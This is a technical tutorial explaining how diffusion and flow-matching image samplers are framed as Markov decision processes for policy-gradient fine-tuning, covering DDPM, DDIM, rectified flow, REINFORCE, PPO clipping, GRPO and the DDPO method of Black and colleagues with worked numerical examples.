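# Diffusion and flow-matching sampling as a Markov decision process for policy-gradient fine-tuning

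## The basic concepts of denoising samplers and policy gradients

Diffusion models and flow-matching models are neural networks that generate images, video or other data by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Developers first train them to imitate a large collection of examples. Policy-gradient fine-tuning, a method from reinforcement learning, is a second stage of training. The model generates samples, a reward function scores each finished sample with a number, and the training algorithm updates the network's weights to make high-scoring samples more probable.

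The second stage is useful because people often want something that imitation does not provide. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses file size as an example. Captions rarely mention file size, so a prompt cannot ask for a picture that compresses well, but any computer can measure the file. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for drawing the right number of objects. An object detector counts them, and the reward is one minus the relative error. If the prompt asks for four dogs and the picture has three, the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

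Both rewards are black boxes that we can evaluate but not usefully differentiate. A slight change to one pixel almost always leaves the dog count unchanged, so the gradient of the count is zero nearly everywhere, and gradient descent through the detector gets no useful signal. Policy gradients avoid this problem because they need only the reward's value.

### Learning to undo added noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, defined the diffusion model known as DDPM. It begins with a fixed forward process that ruins a training image $x_0$, written as a vector of numbers, over $T$ steps (they used 1,000). Step $t$ shrinks the vector slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$, which rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Sums of independent Gaussians are again Gaussian, so one can jump straight to any step. With $\alpha_t =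 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to step $t$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

By the last step almost nothing of the image remains. The partly noised vectors $x_t$ are the *latents*.

Training draws an image, a step and a noise vector at random, forms $x_t$, and has the network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ guess the noise. The loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. (In a text-to-image model the network also receives the prompt, $c$, which the formulas below leave out until they need it.)

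To generate, the sampler must go from $x_t$ back to $x_{t-1}$. For someone who knew $x_0$ this would be easy: Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian whose mean is a weighted sum of $x_0$ and $x_t$. The sampler does not know $x_0$, but a guess at the noise implies a guess at the clean image,

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Putting $\hat x_0$ in place of $x_0$ and simplifying yields the DDPM reverse step:

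$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z, \qquad \mu_\theta(x_t,t) = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} - \frac{\beta_t\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}, \qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$ is a Gaussian with a learned mean and a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$. Ho and colleagues considered setting $\sigma_t^2$ to $\beta_t$ or to the slightly smaller $\tilde\beta_t = \beta_t(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. The Gaussian form is an approximation, because many different images could have led to the same $x_t$ and the true distribution of $x_{t-1}$ averages over all of them. That true distribution is close to a Gaussian only when each step removes little noise, which is one reason for the large number of steps.

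The training loss depends on how each $x_t$ relates to $x_0$, and not on how neighbouring latents relate to each other. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, exploited this freedom to build a whole family of samplers for one trained network, none of which requires retraining:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z, \qquad \sigma_t = \eta\sqrt{\tilde\beta_t}.$$

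The first term moves the sample toward the estimated clean image, the second adds back the right amount of the estimated noise, and the third adds fresh noise. The parameter $\eta$ sets the split between estimated and fresh noise. Setting $\eta=1$ gives the DDPM step, with variance $\tilde\beta_t$. Setting $\eta=0$ removes the fresh noise and gives DDIM, a deterministic sampler whose result depends only on the starting noise. The same formula also allows the sampler to skip steps, for example by using only 50 of the 1,000.

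A one-dimensional example shows the difference between random and deterministic sampling. Take $\bar\alpha_{t-1}=0.40$ and $\bar\alpha_t=0.36$, so that $\beta_t=0.1$, and suppose $x_t=1$ and the network's noise estimate is 0.5. Then $\hat x_0 = (1-0.8\times0.5)/0.6 = 1$. With $\eta=1$, the next latent is a random draw with mean $0.632+0.712\times0.5 = 0.988$ and standard deviation 0.306, and the DDPM formula above gives the same mean. With $\eta=0$, it is exactly $0.632+0.775\times0.5=1.020$. Policy gradients need a probability density for the next latent that varies smoothly with the network's weights. The random draw has such a density, but the deterministic step does not.

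### Flow matching on the straight path

Flow matching reaches a similar sampler by a shorter route. Time is now a continuous variable, with $t=1$ for pure noise and $t=0$ for the finished sample. The rectified-flow version, from Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, joins a data point $x_0$ to a noise vector $x_1$ by a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1.$$

(Their time runs in the opposite direction, which only changes signs.) As $t$ grows, the point moves along this line at the constant rate $x_1 - x_0$. A network $v_\theta(x_t,t)$, called the *velocity*, learns to predict this difference by minimizing the loss $\|(x_1-x_0) - v_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, averaged over random pairs and times.

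Lines from different pairs cross, and at a crossing the network can give only one answer. Least squares settles on the average, so the ideal velocity is the conditional mean

$$v(x,t) = \mathbb E\,[\,x_1 - x_0 \mid x_t = x\,].$$

A sampler needs this averaged field, but nobody can compute it directly for real data. In their work on conditional flow matching, summarised in *StocBench* (2026), Lipman and colleagues showed that regression on the per-pair velocities has the same minimiser as regression on the averaged field.

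Sampling means following the velocity from noise back to data. The rule $\mathrm dx/\mathrm dt = v(x,t)$ is an *ordinary differential equation* (ODE): it states how fast the latent changes at each moment and contains no randomness. The simplest way to solve it numerically is Euler's method, which holds the velocity constant over a short interval of length $h$:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta(x_t,t).$$

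The minus sign is there because $v$ points from data towards noise and the sampler moves the other way. If trajectories were straight, one step with $h=1$ would be enough. The training lines are straight, but the paths that follow the averaged velocity generally bend, so a sampler takes a few dozen steps.

A velocity contains the same information as a noise prediction. Substituting $v = x_1-x_0$ into the definition of $x_t$ gives

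$$x_t - t\,v = x_0, \qquad x_t + (1-t)\,v = x_1.$$

Because a trained network's output approximates an average, $\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta$ estimates the mean clean sample given the current latent, and $\hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$ estimates the mean noise given the same latent.

Suppose the data consist of two equally common numbers, −1 and +1. For a latent of 0.25 at $t=0.5$, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.73 that it came from +1, so the mean clean sample is 0.462. The path equation then gives the mean noise, $(0.25 - 0.5\times0.462)/0.5 = 0.038$. The ideal velocity is therefore $0.038-0.462=-0.424$, and a single step to $t=0$ recovers the mean clean sample, $0.25+0.5\times0.424=0.462$. An Euler step with $h=0.1$ moves the latent to 0.292, nearer to +1. The estimate 0.462 never occurs in the data because it is an average of the two possible values. Estimates of the clean image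 made halfway through sampling are likewise averages over the images that remain possible.

### Marginals, scores and stochastic samplers

The *marginal distribution* $p_t$ is the distribution of a sampler's latents at time $t$ over many runs, regardless of the path each latent took. Liu, Gong and Liu proved that an exact solution of the flow ODE has the same marginals as the straight-line mixtures of data and noise used in training, so it reproduces the data distribution at $t=0$.

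The *score* is the gradient of the log-density of the marginal, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$. It is a vector that points in the direction in which latents become more common. (The word never refers to a reward in what follows.) On the straight path it comes almost free with the velocity. For a known $x_0$ the latent is Gaussian with mean $(1-t)x_0$ and standard deviation $t$, so the gradient of its log-density is

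$$-\frac{x_t-(1-t)x_0}{t^2} = -\frac{x_1}{t}.$$

Averaging over the $x_0$'s that could have produced the latent turns this into the score of the marginal:

$$\nabla_x\log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{\mathbb E[x_1\mid x_t]}{t} = -\frac{x_t+(1-t)\,v(x_t,t)}{t}.$$

In the two-number example the score at 0.25 is $-0.038/0.5=-0.076$. The same argument for a DDPM network gives $-\epsilon_\theta/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$.

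Scores matter because they allow noise to enter the sampler without spoiling the marginals. A *stochastic differential equation* (SDE) adds a random term to an ODE:

$$\mathrm dx = b(x,t)\,\mathrm dt + \sigma_t\,\mathrm dw.$$

Here $b$ is the *drift*, the predictable part of the motion. The symbol $w$ stands for a Wiener process, or Brownian motion, whose increments over separate intervals are independent Gaussians with variance equal to the interval's length. The numerical counterpart of Euler's method is the Euler–Maruyama step, which *Posterior Flow Matching* (2026) pairs with the plain Euler step in the same way. Written for a sampler that moves from noise to data, it is

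$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,b(x_t,t) + \sigma_t\sqrt h\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The drift scales with $h$ and the noise with $\sqrt h$. Variances add, so a hundred steps with variance $\sigma^2/100$ each give a total variance of $\sigma^2$, and this total doesn't depend on the number of steps. Each step is again a Gaussian with a computed mean and a known variance, now $\sigma_t^2h$.

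Adding noise alone would spread the latents out too far, so the drift has to compensate. In the simplest case, every marginal is a standard normal distribution. A sampler that leaves each latent unchanged preserves this distribution, and so does one that multiplies each latent by 0.9 and then adds Gaussian noise of variance 0.19, because the variance remains $0.9^2+0.19=1$. The latents have the same distribution at each time under both samplers, although individual latents change only under the second.

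Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, stated the general fact. Take a noising process $\mathrm dx = f\,\mathrm dt + g\,\mathrm dw$ that turns data into noise. Both of the following, run backwards in time, have its marginals:

$$\mathrm dx = \left[f - g^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t\right]\mathrm dt + g\,\mathrm d\bar w \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm dx = \left[f - \tfrac12 g^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t\right]\mathrm dt.$$

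The first is an SDE (with $\bar w$ a Wiener process in reversed time) and the second is an ODE, the *probability flow ODE*. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a continuous family of samplers between such extremes, all with the same density at each time. Their distributions over whole paths generally differ, as *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) notes. The equivalence also assumes exact scores and infinitely small steps, which real samplers don't have. Even so, Flow-GRPO relied on this equivalence in May 2025 to turn a deterministic flow sampler into a stochastic one.

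### Decisions, rewards and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning models repeated decisions as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, an initial-state distribution, a reward, and a transition rule under which the next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). A *policy* $\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)$ is the distribution over actions $a_k$ in state $s_k$, and a *trajectory* $\tau$ is the full sequence of states and actions. The aim is to find the parameters $\theta$ that maximise the expected total reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb E[R(\tau)]$.

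Black and colleagues fit image generation into this framework by treating each denoising step as an action. The probability of a single step is a Gaussian density, which can be computed, whereas the probability of a finished image under a diffusion model is an intractable integral over every trajectory that could have produced it.

The policy gradient, in the form known as REINFORCE or the score-function estimator, follows from the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. (Statisticians also use "score" for $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$, a gradient in the parameters and not in the latent.) The derivation takes three lines:

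$$\nabla_\theta J = \nabla_\theta\!\int p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)\,\mathrm d\tau = \int p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\mathrm d\tau$$

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log p(s_0) + \sum_k\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k) + \sum_k\log P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)$$

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb E\Big[R(\tau)\sum_k\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\Big]$$

The starting distribution and the transition rule do not depend on $\theta$, so they disappear between the second line and the third. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so it does not have to be differentiable and can come from an object detector or a JPEG encoder.

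For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu_\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-density is $-\|a-\mu_\theta\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu_\theta)/\sigma^2$, where $a-\mu_\theta$ is the noise drawn at that step. An update therefore changes the network's weights to shift the mean in the direction of noise that preceded a high reward.

The estimator is unbiased but noisy. Suppose two images earn rewards of 10 and 11. Plain REINFORCE makes both more probable, the second only slightly more so than the first, and the useful signal is the small difference between two large pushes. The remedy is a *baseline* $b$, a number that one subtracts from the reward. For any $b$ that does not depend on the action,

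$$\mathbb E\,[\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,] = b\int\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta\,\mathrm da = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

so the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged and can greatly reduce its variance. With $b=10.5$ the two images get −0.5 and +0.5, and the update makes the first less probable. The reward relative to a baseline is an estimate of the *advantage*.

Some methods train a second network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead uses the mean reward of a group of samples drawn for the same prompt. It subtracts this mean from each sample's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026, *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*). For example, four images with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, so their group-relative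 advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. GRPO differs from a textbook baseline in two ways. The mean includes the sample's own reward, which shrinks the average gradient slightly without changing its direction, and the division gives extra weight to prompts whose samples all earn nearly the same reward.

### Reusing samples and limiting the update

Generating images is expensive, and it would be wasteful to discard a batch after one update. But REINFORCE assumes that the samples come from the current model, and after one update they no longer do. The *importance ratio* corrects for this:

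$$r_k(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

Weighting by $r$ converts an average over the old policy's actions into an average over the new policy's. A strict correction for a whole trajectory would multiply the ratios of all its steps, but methods such as that of Black and colleagues use each step's ratio alone. This ignores the change in how often the new policy reaches each state, so it is accurate only while the two policies are close.

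For two Gaussians with the same variance the ratio is

$$r = \exp\!\left(\frac{\|a-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2-\|a-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Let the old mean be 0, the standard deviation 0.5 and the recorded action 0.3. If an update moves the mean to 0.1, the ratio is $\exp((0.09-0.04)/0.5)=1.105$. The ratios for separate coordinates multiply, so a hundred coordinates that all moved like this would give $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Image latents have many more coordinates than that.

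Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), published by Schulman and colleagues in 2017, keeps the ratios under control by *clipping*. For each action it maximises

$$\min\big(r\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage and the clip function forces $r$ into the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Take $\varepsilon=0.2$. When a good action ($\hat A=1$) has already reached $r=1.3$, the objective is stuck at 1.2 and its gradient is zero: the action gains nothing from becoming more probable still. A bad action ($\hat A=-1$) that has fallen to $r=0.7$ likewise stops contributing. But if the bad action has become *more* probable, with $r=1.3$, the minimum selects the unclipped value −1.3, and the gradient survives to correct the mistake. Clipping thus removes the incentive to go further in a direction that has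 already paid off. It does not force the ratio back inside the interval, and updates from other samples can still push it out.

Many methods also penalise the distance between the fine-tuned model and the *reference model*, usually a copy from before fine-tuning, so that the pursuit of reward does not ruin everything else the model had learned. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$. Let $p$ and $q$ be Gaussians in $D$ dimensions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The normalising constants cancel, which leaves

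$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{\mathbb E_p\|x-\mu_2\|^2-\mathbb E_p\|x-\mu_1\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\big(\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+D\sigma^2\big)-D\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The per-step penalty is therefore a squared difference between two network outputs, rescaled by the variance of the step (for an Euler–Maruyama step, $\sigma_t^2h$). Computing it requires no samples other than the latent itself.

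The variance in the denominator separates stochastic samplers from deterministic ones here. Means of 0 and 0.1 give a divergence of 0.02 when the standard deviation is 0.5, but 2 when it is 0.05. As the noise goes to zero, the divergence grows without bound, and the importance ratio varies between very large values and values near zero. An ODE sampler is the zero-noise limit. One can still compute the density of its finished sample by tracking how the flow stretches and compresses space, but Liu, Liu and colleagues point out that this requires the divergence of the velocity field, which takes a lot of computation to estimate. They also note that a sampler with no randomness after the starting noise gives reinforcement learning few alternatives to compare.

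## 2023: DDPO treats each denoising step as an action

If a text-to-image model is a policy that receives a prompt $c$ and produces an image $x_0$, REINFORCE needs the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$. Nobody can compute it, because the image's probability is the intractable integral over trajectories:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;\mathrm dx_{1:T}.$$

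For a 50-step sampler, the integral runs over 50 latents with thousands of coordinates each. Estimating it by running the sampler many times as far as $x_1$ and averaging the density $p_\theta(x_0\mid x_1,c)$ is impractical, because that density is practically zero unless $x_1$ is very close to $x_0$, so almost every run would contribute almost nothing.

Researchers addressed this problem in two ways in 2023. Reward-weighted regression treated the whole image as a single action and replaced its log-probability with a bound. Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), by Black and colleagues, treated each denoising step as a separate action with its own log-probability.

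### Reward-weighted regression: one action per image

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, had Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw about 27,500 images for 2,700 simple prompts that specified a number of objects, a colour, a background or a combination of these. People marked each image as good or bad. (They accepted 70% of the images for colour prompts, but only 34% of those for counting prompts.) A small network then learned to predict the marks, and its prediction $r$ served as the reward in the fine-tuning loss

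$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathbb E_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(x_0,c)\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{pre-training}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\big].$$

The first term raises the probability of generated images in proportion to their reward, and the second keeps the model close to its original training data. In a comparison over 120 prompts with nine raters per query, the authors report up to 47% better agreement between image and prompt, with slightly worse image quality. They thought reinforcement learning might do better because it draws new samples as the model changes, but postponed it because of the tuning and engineering it usually requires.

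The loss contains the very log-probability that nobody can compute. Diffusion training offers a substitute. Let $q$ be the fixed noising process. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the integral into an average over noised versions of the image, and Jensen's inequality moves the logarithm inside:

$$\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \log\,\mathbb E_{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb E_{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right].$$

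The right-hand side is the variational bound from which the usual denoising loss is derived. In practice, this means adding fresh noise to a generated image, training the network to remove that noise, and multiplying the loss by a weight that depends on the reward. The training does not use the intermediate latents that the sampler produced while generating the image.

Black and colleagues extended this from one round to many, alternating between sampling and training, and called it by its established name, reward-weighted regression (RWR). They tried two weightings. The first is proportional to $\exp(\beta r)$, where $\beta$ is now an inverse temperature. With $\beta = 0.2$, the value they used, two images with rewards 5 and 7 receive weights of 0.40 and 0.60. The second gives equal weight to the best tenth of the images for each prompt and discards the rest. Neither weighting is ever negative,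 so a poor image can be ignored but cannot push the model away from generating it.

Training with exponential weights on an exact log-likelihood approximately maximises the expected reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence. This guarantee no longer holds when a bound replaces the log-likelihood, because the gap between the two also depends on $\theta$, so training can raise the bound without raising the log-likelihood by the same amount. Black and colleagues concluded that RWR for diffusion models lacks a theoretical justification and optimises the expected reward "only very approximately".

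### Earlier work on generation as a series of decisions

The idea of treating generation as sequential decision-making was eight years old by then. In *Data Generation as Sequential Decision Making*, Bachman and Precup (2015) showed that any model that sets its variables one after another can be treated as a policy for a finite MDP. They trained such policies by guided policy search, in which a guide policy with access to the right answer produces trajectories and the main policy learns to imitate them. The paper has a subsection on the first diffusion model, published by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues earlier in 2015, where the noising process, run backwards from a real image, acts as the guide. Black and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the paper as older than diffusion models. Bachman and Precup's policies learned to reproduce data, without an outside reward.

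Fan and Lee (2023) introduced policy gradients to diffusion sampling in January 2023, in *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning*. They wanted a ten-step sampler to produce images as good as those of a thousand-step one, and they did not require its steps to imitate the noising process in reverse. They trained a critic network, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN), to tell generated images from real ones, and trained the sampler to reduce the difference. They proved that the gradient of this objective has the REINFORCE form, with the critic's value for the finished image in place of the reward. They tested the sampler on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). Their ten-step sampler scored 2.28, compared with 29.43 for the ten-step sampler they started from and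 3.03 for the full thousand-step model.

The critic changed throughout training and measured only how closely samples resembled the data. DDPO kept the derivation but replaced the critic with any fixed reward function.

### The denoising MDP

Black and colleagues wrote out both formulations as decision problems. Side by side they look like this:

| Element | One action per image (RWR) | One action per step (DDPO) |
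|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt $c$ | the prompt, the step number and the current latent, $(c,t,x_t)$ |
| Action | the finished image $x_0$ | the next latent $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$, intractable | $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$, a Gaussian |
| Transition | the episode ends | to $(c,\,t-1,\,x_{t-1})$ with certainty |
| Start | a prompt drawn from $p(c)$ | a prompt drawn from $p(c)$, with $t=T$ and $x_T\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$ |
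| Reward | $r(x_0,c)$ | $r(x_0,c)$ for the action that produces $x_0$, and 0 for every earlier action |

The DDPO state includes the prompt and the step number because the denoising network takes both as inputs. The distribution of the next latent depends only on these and the current latent, so the Markov property holds.

In the denoising MDP, the action is the next latent itself, unlike in a robotics problem, where the action is a motor command and physics determines where the arm ends up. Black and colleagues express this transition with Dirac deltas, distributions that put all their probability on one point. The environment adds no randomness after the start, and there are no unknown dynamics to learn. All later randomness comes from the policy, whose density is known.

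The rewards along a trajectory add up to $r(x_0,c)$, because all but the last are zero. Maximising the total reward in this MDP is therefore the same as maximising the expected reward of finished images.

### From trajectory probabilities to a gradient

The probability of a whole trajectory is the product that stood under the integral, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c) = \log\mathcal N(x_T;0,I) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c).$$

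The first term does not depend on $\theta$. Each of the others is a Gaussian log-density with a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$, so the chain rule through the network's mean gives

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\left(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\big(x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\big).$$

The sampler recorded $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$, the network gives $\mu_\theta$, and one pass of backpropagation multiplies the difference $x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta$ by the Jacobian of $\mu_\theta$. Because the recorded latents are fixed numbers, backpropagation goes through one network evaluation at a time and never through the whole chain of 50 steps. Fan and Lee had pointed out that this avoids the problems of differentiating the reward through the whole sampler, which requires storing the whole chain and can make gradients vanish or explode.

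DDPO comes in two variants. DDPO-SF, named after the score-function estimator, is plain REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\Big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big].$$

It allows one update per batch. DDPO-IS allows several, because it weights each step by its importance ratio:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb E_{\theta_{\text{old}}}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

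The importance ratio times the gradient of the log-density equals the gradient of the ratio, so the importance-sampled gradient estimate is the gradient of the sum of reward-weighted ratios. In practice, Black and colleagues applied PPO's clipping to each ratio.

The move from images to steps costs nothing on average. Differentiating the integral for $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$ and dividing by $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$ gives

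$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;\middle|\;x_0,c\right].$$

The gradient of an image's log-likelihood is intractable, but it equals the mean of the trajectory log-likelihood gradients, which can be computed, over all the denoising trajectories that end in that image. DDPO-SF therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the exact policy gradient for whole images. Its variance is higher than if the image's gradient could be used directly, because two trajectories that end in the same image can give different gradients.

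### One step in numbers

Suppose the latent is a single number. At some step the network outputs a mean of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.2, and the sampler draws 0.7. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{0.7-0.5}{0.2^2} = 5.$$

Say the finished sample earns an advantage of +2. With a learning rate of 0.001 (and the mean itself as the only parameter), the update is $0.001\times2\times5=0.01$, and the mean moves to 0.51, towards the value that preceded a good result. An advantage of −2 would have moved it to 0.49. The importance ratio after the move to 0.51 is

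$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.20^2-0.19^2}{2\times0.04}\right) = e^{0.04875} \approx 1.05,$$

so the draw of 0.7 has become 5% more probable. A second update from the same draw would use the gradient $1.05\times(0.7-0.51)/0.04\approx4.99$, again times the advantage.

Because the variance is in the denominator, the gradient can become very large when the standard deviation is small. For the same draw of 0.7, the gradient is 5 at a standard deviation of 0.2, 500 at 0.02 and 50,000 at 0.002. Such a draw would be very rare at the two smaller values, but the gradient also grows for typical draws, though more slowly. Typical draws lie about one standard deviation from the mean, so their gradients are about $1/\sigma$ in size, or 5, 50 and 500 at these three standard deviations.

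To see what this does to learning, let the reward be the drawn number $x$ itself. The expected reward is then $\mu$, and the true gradient is exactly 1 whatever the variance. With a baseline $b$ and $x=\mu+\sigma z$, the estimate from one draw is

$$\frac{(x-b)(x-\mu)}{\sigma^2} = z^2 + \frac{\mu-b}{\sigma}\,z,$$

which has mean 1 and variance $2+(\mu-b)^2/\sigma^2$. Take a slightly wrong baseline of 0.4. The standard deviation of the estimate is 1.5 at $\sigma=0.2$, about 5 at 0.02 and about 50 at 0.002. An estimate of the gradient to within 0.1 (one standard error) would take 225 draws in the first case and about 250,000 in the last. A perfect baseline would stop the growth in this toy problem. In a real sampler the reward also depends on the noise drawn at all the other steps, which a mean reward per prompt cannot anticipate, and the estimator divides that leftover variation by $\sigma$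 too. At $\sigma=0$ the density no longer exists and the method has nothing to differentiate.

### How Black and colleagues trained

The base model was Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps. Training updated only the denoising network and kept the text encoder and image autoencoder fixed. Each iteration began by generating 256 new images. DDPO-SF made one update from all 256, while DDPO-IS split them into four batches of 64 and made one update per batch. Both accumulated gradients over all 50 steps of every image, for a total of 12,800 single-step gradients per iteration.

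Black and colleagues found that they needed a clip range of $10^{-4}$, much smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning, so clipping began when a ratio left the interval from 0.9999 to 1.0001. In the one-dimensional example above, shifting the mean by 0.00002 would be enough to reach the limit.

DDPO also normalised the rewards separately for each prompt, much as GRPO does, but used a running mean and standard deviation instead of those of a single group.

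Guidance caused an unexpected difficulty. Text-to-image samplers usually rely on *classifier-free guidance*, which evaluates the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

At the guidance weight used here, $w=5$, a noise estimate of 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it combine to $5\times0.5-4\times0.3=1.3$. Black and colleagues at first trained only the prediction with the prompt, and performance fell quickly after the first round. They hypothesized that each update left the guidance weight miscalibrated, so the next round learned from worse samples. Using the guided prediction in training as well as in sampling solved the problem. They demonstrated this with RWR, where guidance in training made no difference in a single round but became essential from the second round on. DDPO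 should also use guidance in training because the sampler draws each latent around the guided mean, so the policy's density is correct only when computed with that mean.

### Results against reward-weighted regression

The main comparison used three rewards. Two were based on the image's JPEG file size, one favoring smaller files and the other larger files, and both used 398 ImageNet animals as prompts. The third was the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear model trained on 176,000 human ratings, with 45 common animals as prompts. Black and colleagues plotted reward against the number of images evaluated, and both DDPO variants beat both RWR variants on all three tasks. DDPO-IS slightly outperformed DDPO-SF, which the researchers attributed to its larger number of updates. The two RWR weightings performed about equally.

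DDPO's higher final reward is more likely due to its objective than to its fresher data. DDPO drew 256 images per iteration and RWR drew 10,000, so RWR spent most of its training on images from an outdated model. Black and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap by varying how often RWR drew new samples. More frequent sampling helped up to a point and then hurt, and RWR did not match DDPO's final reward at any setting.

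The comparison counts reward evaluations, not training computation. Under the paper's listed settings, DDPO computed 2.5 million single-step gradients from 50,000 images. RWR made 2,000 updates with 128 examples each over the same number of images, or 256,000 gradients if each example used one randomly chosen noise level, as in ordinary diffusion training. Counting reward evaluations is reasonable when the reward is slow or expensive to obtain, for instance when it comes from people, but less so for JPEG file size, which takes almost no computation to measure.

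Models rewarded for small files removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left, while those rewarded for large files added fine noise and sharp edges. Fine-tuning on the aesthetics reward shifted the outputs from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings.

A differentiable reward such as the aesthetics predictor also allows an approach without any fine-tuning. Universal guidance, a method by Bansal and colleagues, applies the predictor to the estimated clean image at each step and uses its gradient to steer the sampler. For the prompt "wolf", with 50 samples per method, the mean aesthetic ratings were:

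| Method | Mean rating (± one standard error) |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5.95 ± 0.03 |
| Universal guidance | 6.14 ± 0.05 |
| DDPO-IS after 20,000 reward evaluations | 6.63 ± 0.03 |

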